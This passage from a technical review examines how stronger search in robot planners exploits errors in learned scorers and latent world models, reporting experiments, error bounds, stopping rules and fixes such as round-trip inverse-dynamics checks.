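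Lowering the temperature $\lambda$ from 3 to 0.01 makes the search optimize more strongly. Weighting all 256 copies equally, which Bakshi and Bose call uniform averaging, involves no search. Lowering $\lambda$ adds no samples or computation, so the main experiment varies optimization pressure while keeping the search budget fixed. Most runs also use the simulator's true physics for the rollouts, which removes the encoder and predictor as sources of error and leaves the scorer as the only possible source of a wrong score.

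Two of the tasks, HalfCheetah and Hopper, are simulated walkers with crowd-sourced labels. The others are Meta-World benchmark tasks for a simulated robot arm, such as opening a drawer or sliding a plate. Their labels are either computed synthetically from the true return or made by the two authors, who judged blind. The table gives the mean true return per episode.

| Task and labels | Cloned policy alone | Uniform averaging | Learned scorer, $\lambda=3$ | Learned scorer, $\lambda=0.01$ | True reward as scorer, $\lambda=0.01$ |
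|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, crowd | 412 | 233 | 480 | 262 | 980 |
| Hopper, crowd | 502 | 418 | 468 | 356 | 396 |
| Drawer, 500 synthetic | 898 | 852 | 707 | 504 | 1,090 |
| Drawer, 300 human | 898 | 852 | 851 | 216 | 1,090 |
| Plate-slide, 500 synthetic | 1,111 | 1,051 | 950 | 436 | 1,139 |

Harder search lowered the true return in every row that used a learned scorer. The drop was most extreme for the drawer task with human labels, where the arm opened the drawer in 20 of 20 runs under the gentlest search and in none at any temperature of 0.1 or below. The cloned policy opens the drawer every time without a planner, so harder search made a working policy fail. The scorers ranked between 75% and 97% of held-out label pairs correctly, and a developer could not have foreseen the drop in return from those accuracies.

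Extra labels helped on the drawer task but not on plate-slide. With 2,000 synthetic labels, harder search raised the drawer return from 899 to 948 but cut the plate-slide return from 977 to 319. On a third arm task, opening a window, search helped at every label budget, with returns of 375 to 392 under hard search and 295 without search. Search had no effect on pressing a button.

Bakshi and Bose also plotted the change in return against $d=\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$. Within each task, the points lie near a curve $ad-bd^2$, the form Gao and colleagues fitted to best-of-n. On the walker tasks, return rises at first and peaks near $d=1.2$ and $d=1.0$, which correspond to KL divergences of about 1.4 nats and 1 nat. Putting all the weight on one of 256 plans would give 5.5 nats. On the drawer and plate-slide tasks with 500 labels, return falls from the start. On the drawer task, the initial slope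 rises roughly with the logarithm of the number of labels and turns positive at about 1,200 labels.

### Why the experiment needs a perfect scorer

Return can fall under harder search even when the scorer is accurate, because the planner looks only 20 steps ahead and a plan can be excellent over those steps but disastrous afterwards. To separate this effect from errors in the learned scorer, Bakshi and Bose repeated the runs using the true reward function to score proposals from the same planner. Any loss of return with the true reward comes from the planner, and the gap between the two scorers at equal search strength comes from errors in the learned one.

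In Hopper, the return with the perfect scorer fell by 179 points, from 575 to 396, as search hardened. At temperatures of 1 or below, the hopper fell over before the end of most episodes, which cannot be predicted from a 20-step return. The return with the learned scorer fell by 112 points over the same range, and at hard search the two scorers differ by 40 points, about the size of the standard errors. Without the perfect scorer as a control, Hopper would look like a clear case of overoptimization, but because the return fell with both scorers, the drop is little evidence about the learned one.

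On the other tasks, the control strengthens the case for overoptimization. With more search, HalfCheetah's return rose from 884 to 980 under the perfect scorer and fell under the learned one. At hard search, the gap in return between the two scorers is 590 to 720 points on HalfCheetah, plate-slide and the drawer task with synthetic labels. A guardrail experiment would need the same control, because a robot can hit a hazard just past its planning horizon even with a flawless hazard cost.

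Two smaller checks move the setup closer to the planners in the first section. In one, the planner predicted states with five small networks trained on logged transitions instead of the simulator. At hard search, the perfect scorer still beat the cloned policy, scoring 688 on HalfCheetah and 1,013 on the drawer. With the learned scorer, results still fell, from 377 to 255 on HalfCheetah and from 842 to 650 on the drawer. On HalfCheetah, replacing the true physics with learned dynamics lowered the hard-search result by 292 points with the perfect scorer but only 7 with the learned one. The effects of dynamics error and scorer error therefore do not simply add, which is a reason to vary them separately in a factorial design. Because these networks predict the robot's state directly, this check does not cover information lost in an encoder.

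In the other check, the scorer used 64 × 64 pixel camera frames. It ranked held-out drawer pairs about as well as the state-based scorer did (0.87 against 0.88), but under hard search the drawer opened in only 1 of 10 runs, compared with 11 of 20 for the state-based scorer. The return fell from 791 at $\lambda=3$ to 283 under hard search.

### Accurate labels that make a bad target

Of the scorers Bakshi and Bose trained, the human-label scorer for the drawer had the highest held-out accuracy (0.97) but was the worst to plan against. Its labels were good, agreeing with the true return 97.6% of the time when the labeller chose a winner.

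The trouble seems to come from the 55 pairs out of 300 that the labeller could not tell apart. With all 300 pairs in true order, hard search opened the drawer in 6 of 10 runs, and it did equally well with 55 pairs dropped at random. With only the 245 decided pairs, also in true order, it never opened the drawer. So neither the few wrong labels nor the smaller number of pairs explains the failure. The training data lacked the order of the close pairs, and the planner compares 256 slight variations of one plan, so almost all of its comparisons are between close pairs.

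A guardrail trained on clear cases could have the same weakness. Ratings of obvious collisions and obviously safe passes would give high test accuracy but leave the cost poorly determined near the boundary, where it must distinguish plans that barely clear a hazard from plans that don't.

The recorded episodes show two kinds of failure. With synthetic labels, the arm lifted its hand into a corner of the workspace that the training data never covered, and the scorer's rating of the executed episode rose as the true return fell. With human labels, the arm pulled at the air about 10 cm short of the handle, and the rating of the executed episode fell along with the return. Bakshi and Bose interpret the first failure as the search finding states that the scorer overrates, and the second as the search selecting plans whose apparent advantage disappears on replanning. They have not proved either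 mechanism. If they are right, comparing a plan's predicted score with the score of the executed episode could catch the second kind of failure but would miss the first.

### How much true return a wrong score can cost

Lemma 1 of the paper bounds the damage from a wrong scorer at a single planning step. It is a change-of-measure bound, which converts a statement about errors under one set of weights into a statement about errors under another.

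Let $J_i$ be the true return of proposal $i$ and $e_i=\hat J_i-J_i$ the scorer's error, with standard deviation $\sigma_e$ across the $N$ proposals. Let $w_i$ be the planner's weight on proposal $i$, scaled so that the weights average 1. Equal weights are then all 1, and the distance from equal weights is

$$s=\sqrt{\frac1N\sum_i (w_i-1)^2}.$$

The square of $s$ is the chi-squared divergence from equal weighting (some authors include a factor of one half). Let $\hat\Delta$ be the gain in average predicted return from using the weights $w_i$ instead of equal ones, and $\Delta$ the gain in average true return. The lemma is

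$$\Delta\;\ge\;\hat\Delta-\sigma_e\,s .$$

The proof takes three steps. Subtracting one gain from the other leaves only the errors:

$$\hat\Delta-\Delta=\frac1N\sum_i (w_i-1)\,e_i .$$

The terms $w_i-1$ sum to zero, so subtracting the mean error $\bar e$ from every $e_i$ doesn't change the average of the products $(w_i-1)e_i$. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then bounds this average by the product of the two standard deviations, $s\,\sigma_e$. Equality holds when the errors are largest exactly where the weights are largest, so no better bound is possible from $\sigma_e$ and $s$ alone.

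The spill example from the first section reaches this worst case. With return defined as minus cost, the scorer overrates plan A by 5.5 and scores the other four plans correctly, so $\sigma_e=2.2$. A planner that puts all its weight on A has $s=\sqrt{5-1}=2$ and a predicted gain of 2.0 over the average plan. By the lemma, its true gain is at least $2.0-2.2\times2=-2.4$. Plan A truly costs 7.0 and the average plan 4.6, so the true gain equals this bound.

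The same calculation explains why hard search guarantees less as $N$ grows. Executing the single top plan out of $N$ gives $s=\sqrt{N-1}$, so the guaranteed gain is

$$\max_i\hat J_i-\frac1N\sum_i\hat J_i-\sigma_e\sqrt{N-1}.$$

The top plan's lead over the average grows slowly with $N$, roughly as $\sqrt{\log N}$ for normally distributed scores, while the subtracted term grows as $\sqrt N$. The next table uses the standard deviation of the predicted returns as its unit.

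| $N$ | Typical lead of the top plan | $\sqrt{N-1}$ | Error spread above which nothing is guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.0 | 1.7 | 0.59 |
| 16 | 1.8 | 3.9 | 0.46 |
| 64 | 2.3 | 7.9 | 0.30 |
| 256 | 2.8 | 16.0 | 0.18 |

For a fixed spread of errors, the largest possible error on a single plan grows with the number of plans, because the whole spread can come from that plan. The return may not fall with the guarantee, since real errors may not be arranged so badly. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, bound the shortfall of best-of-n sampling using two terms. One shrinks roughly as $1/N$, as a good response becomes more likely to be in the batch, and the other grows as $\sqrt{N\varepsilon^2}$, where $\varepsilon^2$ is the mean squared error of the reward model. They also construct problems in which the errors are arranged badly enough that best-of-n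 loses at the second rate, up to logarithmic factors. Lemma 1 is a tighter form of the inequality behind their bounds, because it counts only the spread of the errors and not their mean.

### When to stop searching

Since the lemma's bound falls as $s$ grows, a cautious planner can choose the weights that maximize the bound. By Theorem 1, if the assumed error spread $\sigma$ is at least the standard deviation $\sigma_{\hat J}$ of the predicted returns across the proposals, equal weights are optimal and the planner should not search. This is because the predicted gain is at most $s\,\sigma_{\hat J}$ by Cauchy–Schwarz, so the guaranteed gain is at most $s(\sigma_{\hat J}-\sigma)$, which is never positive. In the spill example, $\sigma_{\hat J}$ is 1.46 and the error spread is 2.2, so the planner averages all five plans and the robot takes a detour of 1.0 m, clear of the spill.

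If $\sigma$ is smaller than $\sigma_{\hat J}$, the optimal weights are

$$w_i=\max\!\big(0,\;(\hat J_i-\tau)/\lambda\big),$$

where $\tau$ makes the weights average 1 and $\lambda$ satisfies $\lambda s=\sigma$. Proposals that score below $\tau$ get no weight, and above it the weight rises in a straight line instead of exponentially. This is chi-squared-regularized MPPI. *Variational Inference MPC using Tsallis Divergence* (2021) had already derived a family of planners that connects MPPI with CEM, and these weights come from that family.

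The lemma compares averages over plans, but MPPI executes an average of plans and then replans, so Bakshi and Bose claim a guarantee only for the selection part of the closed loop. On plate-slide, most of the loss came from the difference between what looks best over 20 steps and what is best for the episode, which the guarantee does not cover.

Chi-squared divergence has an advantage over KL because a KL penalty stays small when a rare plan becomes somewhat less rare. Suppose one plan has a probability of one in a million, the scorer overrates it by 1,000 and has no other error, and search raises its probability to 1%. The error spread under the starting distribution is 1, and the average error rises by 10. The KL divergence is only 0.08 nats, so the formula for light-tailed scores from the previous section would allow a rise of at most 0.4. The distance $s$ is 10, equal to the rise. *Catastrophic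 Goodhart* proves that when a language model's reward error is heavy-tailed, some policies obtain arbitrarily high reward under a KL penalty while being no more useful than the base model.

*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan et al., 2024) introduced chi-squared regularization as a remedy for overoptimization in language models. With rewards between 0 and $R$ and a penalty weight $\beta$, the best policy under a KL penalty can make a response up to about $e^{R/\beta}$ times as likely as under the reference policy. Adding a chi-squared term to the KL penalty lowers this limit to about $1+R/\beta$. For $R/\beta=10$, the limits are about 22,000 and 11, up to constants.

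In the planner experiments, the shape of the weights mattered less than the theory might suggest. Exponential and chi-squared weights gave similar true returns at equal distance $d$, so the chi-squared weights helped mainly by keeping $d$ smaller. Gao and colleagues found something similar with their KL penalty.

### Measuring the scorer on the planner's own proposals

The stopping rule depends on the error spread $\sigma_e$, which nobody knows in advance. A common substitute is the disagreement among several scorers trained on the same labels. In these experiments, the disagreement underestimated $\sigma_e$ by a factor of up to 2.8 because the scorers had errors in common.

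Held-out accuracy is no better a guide, because it is measured on different plans from the ones the planner proposes. The 500-label drawer scorer ranked 88% of held-out pairs correctly, but its scores on the planner's proposals had a correlation of only 0.07 with the true returns. If both are normally distributed, the scorer would order about 52% of pairs of proposals correctly, barely better than chance. The Hopper scorer had a correlation of only 0.08 with the true reward per step on its labelled data, but 0.66 on the proposals. A formula based on the correlation on the proposals predicted the initial slope of the return curve to within 6% in 11 of 13 settings.

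Bakshi and Bose therefore calibrate the rule on the proposals themselves. Someone ranks 100 pairs of them, and $c$ is the share that the scorer orders the same way. For normally distributed returns, the correlation is

$$\hat\rho=\sin\!\big(\pi(c-\tfrac12)\big),$$

and the rule uses $\sigma=\sigma_{\hat J}\sqrt{1-\hat\rho^{\,2}}$. A scorer that agrees on 75 of 100 pairs has $\hat\rho=0.71$ and an assumed error spread of 0.71 times the spread of its scores, so the planner searches, but gently. If the scorer agrees on 50 or fewer, the planner does not search. By the same relation, executing the top one of 256 plans would carry a positive guarantee only for a scorer with a correlation above about 0.98.

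The stopping rule with the true error spread never lost at the 2,042 states from the cloned policy's episodes, and its average gain ranged from 0.05 to 0.53 standard deviations across the 13 settings. Standard MPPI at hard search gained more on average in 10 of the 13 settings, but lost between 1.6 and 8.0 standard deviations at its worst state. The calibrated version of the stopping rule, with an oracle ranking the pairs by true return, lost at most 0.22 standard deviations at its worst state in 12 of the 13 settings. The worst state matters more than the average for a guardrail, because replanning gives the agent many chances to reach a bad state.

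Calibration with human rankings was less reliable. When the author whose labels had trained the drawer scorer also ranked the 100 pairs, the rule relied too heavily on the scorer, and the drawer opened in 5 of 10 runs. With the other author's rankings, the planner barely searched and opened the drawer in all 10. Random labelling mistakes make the rule more conservative, but mistakes shared by the labeller and the scorer make the scorer look better than it is. Both people also called about 70% of the pairs ties, which left only the easy pairs. Correcting for the ties raised the result with the first author's rankings to 10 of 10 runs.

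### What the fixes cost

The next table compares fixes by mean true return. The cautious ensemble scores a plan by the mean of five scorers' scores minus one standard deviation. The first four rows use $\lambda=0.01$.

| Method | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Drawer, synthetic | Drawer, human | Plate-slide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard MPPI | 262 | 356 | 504 | 216 | 436 |
| Chi-squared weights | 364 | 303 | 480 | 211 | 448 |
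| Cautious ensemble | 295 | 374 | 801 | 261 | 406 |
| Chi-squared weights, ensemble mean | 485 | 448 | 538 | 219 | 360 |
| Automatic temperature | 521 | 569 | 650 | 262 | 662 |
| Calibrated rule, oracle pairs | 357 | 539 | 840 | 852 | 959 |
| CEM, optimistic | 423 | 195 | 260 | 129 | 68 |

The cautious ensemble works on the drawer task with synthetic labels, where the search reaches unfamiliar states and the five scorers rate them differently. It helps little with human labels, where the scorers all give high scores to the same wrong plans. No fix works with human labels when the temperature is fixed at a low value.

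The calibrated rule is the safest, with success in all 50 runs of each arm task in the table, largely because it searches less. It scores 840 and 959, below the 852 and 1,051 of uniform averaging. With human labels it scores 852, the same as uniform averaging, because it did not search. The cloned policy alone beats it in all three columns. The rule also gives up part of the gain on window-open, where the scorer could have been trusted. On the drawer and the plate, the rule only limits the harm the planner can do, so someone who already has a good cloned policy would gain nothing by adding the planner. On Hopper, the rule beats the cloned policy, 539 to 502.

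CEM did worst on the arm. The version in the table scores a plan by the ensemble mean plus one standard deviation, which rewards uncertainty, but its returns also collapsed without that bonus and at a matched sampling budget. CEM was the strongest optimizer in the study when it used the perfect scorer.

Without a larger label budget, hard search on the drawer task outperformed the cloned policy only when some of the labels went to episodes the planner had produced. Bakshi and Bose trained a scorer on 250 recorded pairs, planned with it, and spent the other 250 labels on the resulting episodes. Standard hard search then scored 834 instead of 504, and the cautious ensemble scored 975 with 10 successes in 10 runs, about as good as with 2,000 labels on recorded data. This method requires the robot to execute plans made with a half-trained scorer before anyone can label them. That is harmless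 in a simulator, but training a guardrail this way on real hardware would mean letting some of the accidents it is meant to prevent happen first.

### Best-of-N with a learned verifier

Many robot systems now use a simpler search, in which a vision-language-action model (a network that turns camera images and an instruction into robot actions) proposes $N$ actions and a learned verifier picks one. Bakshi and Bose tested a version in which the candidates were noisy copies of the cloned policy's action. With a verifier trained on 500 pairs, picking from 16 candidates scored 530 on the drawer and 375 on plate-slide, while a single noisy action scored 755 and 878. With 2,000 pairs, selection beat a single noisy action at every $N$ they tried.

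Experiments with larger models give mixed results on whether more samples help. In *RoboMonkey*, Kwok, Agia and colleagues (2025) measured how far the action each verifier chose was from the demonstrator's, using 1,000 recorded states. With V-GPS, an earlier value function trained by offline reinforcement learning, this error grew again beyond 8 samples. Their own verifier, trained on 20 million synthetic comparisons, kept improving up to 64 samples and cut the error by 21%. However, they had trained it to prefer actions close to the demonstrator's, which is also what the test measures, and neither curve measures task success. On the same kind of measure, *Scaling Verification Can Be More Effective than Scaling Policy Learning* (2026) reports an error of 0.166 for one action, 0.149 for the best of 4 and 0.147 for the best of 16, so nearly all the gain came from the first 4 samples.

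*DIVER* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) did measure task success, which rose with each increase in the number of candidates. On ten long simulated manipulation tasks, the policy $\pi_0$ succeeded in 83.5% of episodes with a single sample, and in 84.0%, 86.3%, 87.5% and 89.3% when a verifier chose among 4, 8, 16 and 32 candidates. On a real arm controlled by a newer policy, choosing among 16 candidates raised success from 58.3% to 71.9%. The verifier learned from successes and failures of the same policy that proposes the candidates, so its training data cover the region it selects from, much as the labels on the planner's own episodes do.

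The best-of-n formula gives 2.5 nats of selection for 32 samples and 3.2 for 64. A CEM planner that keeps 30 elites from 300 samples applies about 2.3 nats in every iteration.

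## More cross-entropy iterations on DINO-WM, LeWM and JEPA-WM

Bakshi and Bose mostly tested a learned scorer with perfect rollouts. A planner that uses a latent world model to reach a goal image instead has a fixed cost formula, and its errors come from the learned encoder and predictor. Researchers have tested whether longer search also exploits these errors, first with models that predict measured states directly and later with latent ones.

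In *Regularizing Trajectory Optimization with Denoising Autoencoders*, Boney, Di Palo and colleagues (2019) treated planning with a learned model as an adversarial attack by the agent on its own model. In an adversarial attack, someone optimizes an input until a neural network gives a confident wrong answer. A planner similarly optimizes actions until the model predicts a good result, which may be wrong. Boney and colleagues expected this problem to occur more often with more efficient optimizers.

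One of their examples is a simulated chemical reactor with three valves and a pressure shutdown limit of 3,000 kPa. They trained a recurrent network on about half a million steps of ordinary operation, then optimized a 30-hour valve schedule with 10,000 iterations of Adam, a gradient-based method. The objective rewarded a production rate of 130 kmol per hour and a pressure of 2,850 kPa. When they ran the schedule in the simulator, the pressure exceeded the shutdown limit and the outcome was far from the prediction. This did not test a guardrail, because the objective included pressure only as a target.

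They also compared predicted and true reward during optimization. In Cartpole, which has one action dimension, the two stayed close. In HalfCheetah, which has six, the true reward fell under Adam while the predicted reward stayed high. The gap was smaller under CEM.

To penalize unfamiliar plans, they trained a denoising autoencoder, a network that removes added noise from recorded windows of states and actions. Its output $g(x)$ is close to $x$ when the window $x$ is familiar and further from it when the window is unfamiliar, so the planner subtracts a multiple of $\|g(x)-x\|^2$ from the predicted reward. With this penalty, the reactor reached its targets in about ten hours and stayed close to the prediction. On HalfCheetah, CEM's average return rose from 10,955 to 12,967, although each average has a spread of around 3,000. The penalty also discouraged exploration. Agents that learned from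 their own penalized plans stopped improving after about ten episodes, much as Byrnes feared with this kind of fix.

### Executing the plan after every iteration

In the preprint *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, Tian, Wen and Li (2026) systematically measured the effect in released versions of three latent world models, all co-authored by LeCun. DINO-WM predicts the features of DINOv2, a frozen image encoder. LeWM trains its encoder and predictor together from pixels, and JEPA-WM is another joint-embedding model.

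Tian and colleagues' main experiments use DINO-WM on Wall and LeWM on TwoRoom and Cube. In Wall and TwoRoom, an agent has to pass through a door between two rooms, and in Cube, a robot arm moves a cube. Each problem consists of a start and a goal, with 148 problems on Wall and 200 on each of the others. The models predict one latent per block of five actions, and a plan covers five blocks. In each of 30 iterations, CEM draws 300 samples and keeps 30 elites. After every iteration, they executed the current mean plan from the start and recorded whether it reached the goal. They also applied the planner's cost to the frame the simulator reached, which gives a true cost to compare with the predicted one.

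On Wall, success peaked at 0.56 (about 83 of 148 problems) after 11 iterations, then fell to 0.39 (about 58) after 30 and 0.28 (about 41) after 60. The median predicted cost kept falling over the 30 iterations, while the median true cost rose after the 11th. Success fell much less on Cube, from 0.68 to 0.64, and on TwoRoom, from 0.80 to 0.77. Across the three tasks, the search cut the predicted cost by a factor of 30 to 200.

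A failure in these experiments means the plan missed its goal. Tian and colleagues did not count collisions or other unsafe events, and goal success is a poor measure of safety because a plan can pass through a hazard and still reach its goal, or miss the goal without causing harm. An adversarial plan does resemble an undetected violation in that the model predicts a good outcome and execution produces a bad one.

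### How often the planner loses a solved problem

As iterations increase, a planner can start failing some problems it had solved while solving new ones, so the change in success rate understates the losses. Tian and colleagues therefore count the problems solved by the plan from at least one iteration, and define the adversarial rate as the share of these that the final plan fails. On Wall, CEM solved 122 problems at some iteration, and its final plan failed 64 of them (52%). No single iteration solved more than about 83, so stopping at the same iteration on every problem would not have solved all 122.

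They ran the test on thirteen combinations of world model, task and planner. The additional tasks are PushT (pushing a block), PointMaze (steering a point through a maze) and Reacher (moving a jointed arm).

| Task | Planner and world model | Adversarial rate | Solved problems that the final plan lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wall | MPPI with DINO-WM | 68% | 75 of 111 |
| Wall | CEM with DINO-WM | 52% | 64 of 122 |
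| Wall | MPPI with JEPA-WM | 32% | 35 of 110 |
| Wall | CEM with JEPA-WM | 14% | 15 of 104 |
| Reacher | CEM with LeWM | 47% | 64 of 137 |
| Cube | MPPI with LeWM | 17% | 25 of 151 |
| Cube | CEM with LeWM | 16% | 25 of 152 |
| TwoRoom | MPPI with LeWM | 7% | 13 of 185 |
| TwoRoom | CEM with LeWM | 7% | 12 of 165 |
| PushT | CEM with LeWM | 8% | 15 of 178 |
| PushT | CEM with JEPA-WM | 6% | 3 of 48 |
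| PushT | CEM with DINO-WM | 0% | 0 of 46 |
| PointMaze | CEM with DINO-WM | 0% | 0 of 50 |

The seven rates of 14% or more cover all three world models and both planners. The other six are 8% or less, so a long search often does little harm. Each of the two zeros comes from about 50 problems, so the true rate could be as high as about 6%. MPPI had a higher rate than CEM on Wall and nearly the same rate on Cube and TwoRoom. The task seems to matter more than the planner, since DINO-WM has the two highest rates on Wall and the two lowest on PushT and PointMaze.

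The adversarial rate can be high without any downward trend in success. Suppose each iteration's plan succeeded at random half the time. After 30 iterations, nearly every problem would have been solved at least once, and the final plan would fail half of them. The adversarial rate would then be 50%, even with a flat success curve. Wall's success curve falls steeply, so chance cannot explain most of its rate. On Cube, the final plan failed 25 problems that an earlier plan had solved, but it solved only about nine fewer problems than the best iteration.

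### More samples and more iterations

Tian and colleagues also enlarged the search budget in two ways, by tripling the samples and by doubling the iterations.

| Samples × iterations | Rollouts per plan | Wall | Cube | TwoRoom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 × 30 | 9,000 | 0.39 | 0.64 | 0.77 |
| 300 × 60 | 18,000 | 0.28 | 0.64 | 0.75 |
| 900 × 30 | 27,000 | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.76 |

On Wall, more iterations lowered success and a larger batch of samples raised it, even though the larger batch used more computation. On Cube, the larger batch lowered success. Tian and colleagues found no significant gain from either change, although wider search has helped in other experiments. With 148 problems, the standard error of a success rate near 0.4 is about 0.04, so the rise from 0.39 to 0.45 may be noise.

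One reason to expect extra iterations to do more damage than extra samples is that each iteration starts from plans that earlier errors helped select. If errors are independent, tripling the batch raises the average underestimate of the chosen plan's cost only from $2.9\sigma$ to $3.2\sigma$.

Tian and colleagues saw this happen when they executed 50 candidates from single iterations on Wall. On average, 85% of a difference in predicted cost between two candidates carried over to their true costs at iteration 10, but only 44% did at iteration 20. If the model's errors were independent of the true costs, the formula for the noisy proxy score in the section on reward models would apply, and the variance of the errors would have grown from 0.18 to 1.27 times the variance of the true costs. One likely reason is that CEM narrows its search to similar plans, whose true costs differ little, so the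 model's errors affect the ranking more. If the share had been 44% on every problem, true costs would still have improved slowly. The median true cost was rising by then, so the share was presumably negative on many problems.

An average over all candidates can hide this loss of ranking accuracy. *Learning Intrinsic Dynamics in Latent World Models* also executes candidates to compare their predicted and realized latent costs, and notes that a rank correlation summarizes the whole batch while CEM uses only the lowest-cost candidates. It therefore also measures the overlap between the 10% of candidates with the lowest predicted costs and the 10% with the lowest realized costs. CEM keeps the same share when it selects 30 elites from 300 samples.

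Results from gradient-based planners don't always fit Boney and colleagues' expectation that stronger optimizers do worse. In *Learning World Models through Contrastive Identification of Actions* (2026), gradient planning on Cube improved from 66.1% to 72.2% between 10 and 30 iterations with one world model, then stayed about level, reaching 72.7% at 200. With another model, it rose from 66.3% to 79.1%. More iterations did not hurt in either case, although they did hurt CEM with LeWM on the same task.

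Overoptimization also depends on which variables the planner can change. In *Parallel Stochastic Gradient-Based Planning for World Models*, Psenka, Rabbat and colleagues (2026) studied planners that adjust the intermediate latents as well as the actions. They found that, even for states far from the goal, tiny changes to the latent could make the model predict reaching the goal in one step with no action. Their planner therefore blocks gradients through the latent inputs. CEM samples only actions, so it can exploit these altered latents only if some action sequence leads the predictor to them.

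### Why the model's own scores miss the failures

One remedy is to let the planner search and then reject suspicious plans. Tian and colleagues tested several scores for detecting such plans on problems that CEM had already solved, where every later plan either still succeeded or had turned adversarial. They measured each score's AUROC, the probability that a random failing plan gets a more suspicious score than a random successful one, which is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect detector.

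The predicted cost got 0.51 on Wall and 0.55 on Cube. A novelty score, the distance from the last predicted latent to its nearest neighbour in the training data, got 0.47 on Wall and 0.46 on Cube. The best of several other novelty scores reached 0.56 on Wall and 0.63 on Cube.

Novelty scores do badly here because the planner already brings the predicted final state close to real data. The goal latent comes from a real image, so lowering the distance to it has this effect even when the prediction is wrong. All but one of the adversarial plans on Wall, and 95% of those on Cube, had predicted final states as close to the training data as real frames are. A guardrail that checked only the predicted states would have the same weakness, because the predicted trajectory would look normal even though the agent will not follow it.

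The actions are slightly more informative. On Wall, the largest action had an AUROC of 0.61, and the share of actions outside the training range had an AUROC of 0.63. On Cube, where only 3% of actions leave that range, neither exceeded 0.56. Clipping every sampled action to the training range lowered the adversarial rate on Wall from 52% to 37% but left it at 16% on Cube. The planner on Cube combined actions within the range into sequences that the model mispredicted.

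Unusual actions also do not always mean failure. In *Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models*, Pham and Bera (2026) followed one CEM search on PushT with LeWM. CEM reduced the latent cost to 4.40, below the 4.75 of the expert's plan, while its largest action grew to 2.32 times the expert's. Yet when Tian and colleagues tested CEM with LeWM on PushT, the final plan failed on only 8% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved.

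### Wrong position labels in the Wall data

Tian and colleagues traced most of the Wall result to an error in the released training data. The agent moves two units per unit of action in the camera frames, but only one in the stored positions. The model learned both rates, so its predicted position moves half as far as the real agent. A plan that moves the predicted position 10 units therefore moves the real agent 20. CEM found such plans, whose actions were too large.

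Fine-tuning on positions corrected with the simulator raised the final plan's success rate from 0.39 to 0.82 and cut the adversarial rate from 52% to 5%. Positions read from the frames worked about as well, giving a success rate of 0.85 and an adversarial rate of 3%. Extra training alone does not explain the improvement. On 50 problems, the same fine-tuning reached a success rate of 0.84 with corrected labels but only 0.42 with the original ones.

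The steep Wall curve thus mostly shows the effect of one systematic data error under long search, so it is a poor guide to planning with clean data. Tian and colleagues did not trace the 47% rate on Reacher or the 16% rate on Cube to a similar cause, so data errors may not explain those rates.

The error did not show up in the model's validation loss, presumably because the held-out data had the same wrong labels. For a guardrail, this matters as much as the size of the error. A lower validation loss does not guarantee a lower adversarial rate either. When Tian and colleagues re-estimated some normalization statistics in the TwoRoom model, its validation loss fell from 0.066 to 0.012, but the adversarial rate rose slightly, from 7% to 10%.

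### Reading the actions back from the prediction

A plan's predicted states should be consistent with its actions. *ACID* (Seo, Kim and Kwak, 2026) checks this with an inverse-dynamics model, which infers the action that led from one state to the next. For each predicted transition, the method adds the mismatch between the inferred and planned actions to the planning cost. The paper reports consistent gains across four world models and six tasks, and accuracy equal to the baseline's with much less planning computation.

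Tian and colleagues adapted this idea to models that predict one latent per block of five actions. Two such latents show how far the agent moved in total but not how it divided the movement. In one dimension, the blocks $(1,1,1,1,1)$ and $(5,0,0,0,0)$ both move it 5 units. A network that output the first block would give the second a squared error of $4^2+4\times1^2=20$, even if the predicted movement were perfectly accurate. On TwoRoom, a network that predicted the individual actions did no better than predicting their mean, while one that predicted their sum explained 96% of the variation.

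Their round-trip check therefore compares sums. Let $s(a_t)$ be the sum of the actions in block $t$ and $g_\phi$ the inverse-dynamics network. A plan of $H$ blocks has the residual

$$r(a)=\frac1H\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\big\|g_\phi(\hat z_t,\hat z_{t+1})-s(a_t)\big\|^2,$$

and the planner minimizes

$$\tilde c(a)=\hat c(a)+\beta\,\frac{\sigma(\hat c)}{\sigma(r)}\,r(a).$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation over the current candidates. Dividing by $\sigma(r)$ and multiplying by $\sigma(\hat c)$ puts the two terms on the same scale, so $\beta$ alone determines the residual's weight. The network trains in minutes and increases planning time by 0.2% to 3.1%.

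The residual only has to be larger for the adversarial plan than for the best genuine one, by enough to offset the adversarial plan's lower predicted cost, so it does not have to identify every bad plan. On Wall, the oversized actions do not match the predicted movement, so they get a large residual.

With the check, success after 30 iterations rose from 0.39 to 0.76 on Wall, and the adversarial rate fell from 52% to 10%. MPPI on Wall with JEPA-WM improved from 0.56 to 0.94. On Reacher, where torques do not simply add up to a movement, success rose only from 0.37 to 0.41. The check did not significantly help planners with low adversarial rates, and some did worse. CEM with JEPA-WM on PushT fell from 0.67 to 0.52, and CEM with DINO-WM on PointMaze fell from 1.00 to 0.92. Tian and colleagues therefore recommend measuring the adversarial rate first and omitting the check if the rate is low.

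On Wall, longer search reduced success even with the check, from 0.76 at 30 iterations to 0.65 at 60. Success without the check fell by the same amount, 0.11. The planner minimizes the residual along with the cost, so it may eventually find plans that have low values for both but still fail.

The check also covers only one source of guardrail failure. In the spill example, only the learned hazard cost is wrong. Plan A's actions agree with its predicted states, so its residual is zero and the robot still drives through the spill.

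### How the other remedies compare

The table shows the success of CEM's final plan without replanning. For the early-stopping row, Tian and colleagues chose the iteration using separate problems. The next row uses the iteration that did best on the test problems.

| Method | Wall | Cube | TwoRoom |
|---|---|---|---|
| CEM, 30 iterations | 0.39 | 0.64 | 0.77 |
| Action clipping | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.70 |
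| Early stopping | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| Best iteration in hindsight | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.80 |
| Ensemble disagreement penalty | 0.61 | – | – |
| Per-action check | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| Round-trip check | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| Corrected labels, no check | 0.82 | – | – |

Early stopping can reach the peak of the curve but not exceed it, because different problems need different numbers of iterations. The ensemble penalty uses disagreement among five predictors, which some safety filters also use to set their margins. Predictors trained on the same wrong labels tend to make the same mistake, which may be why the penalty performs worse than the check. The per-action row comes from a reimplementation of ACID's target with Tian and colleagues' own network, so it does not measure the original system.

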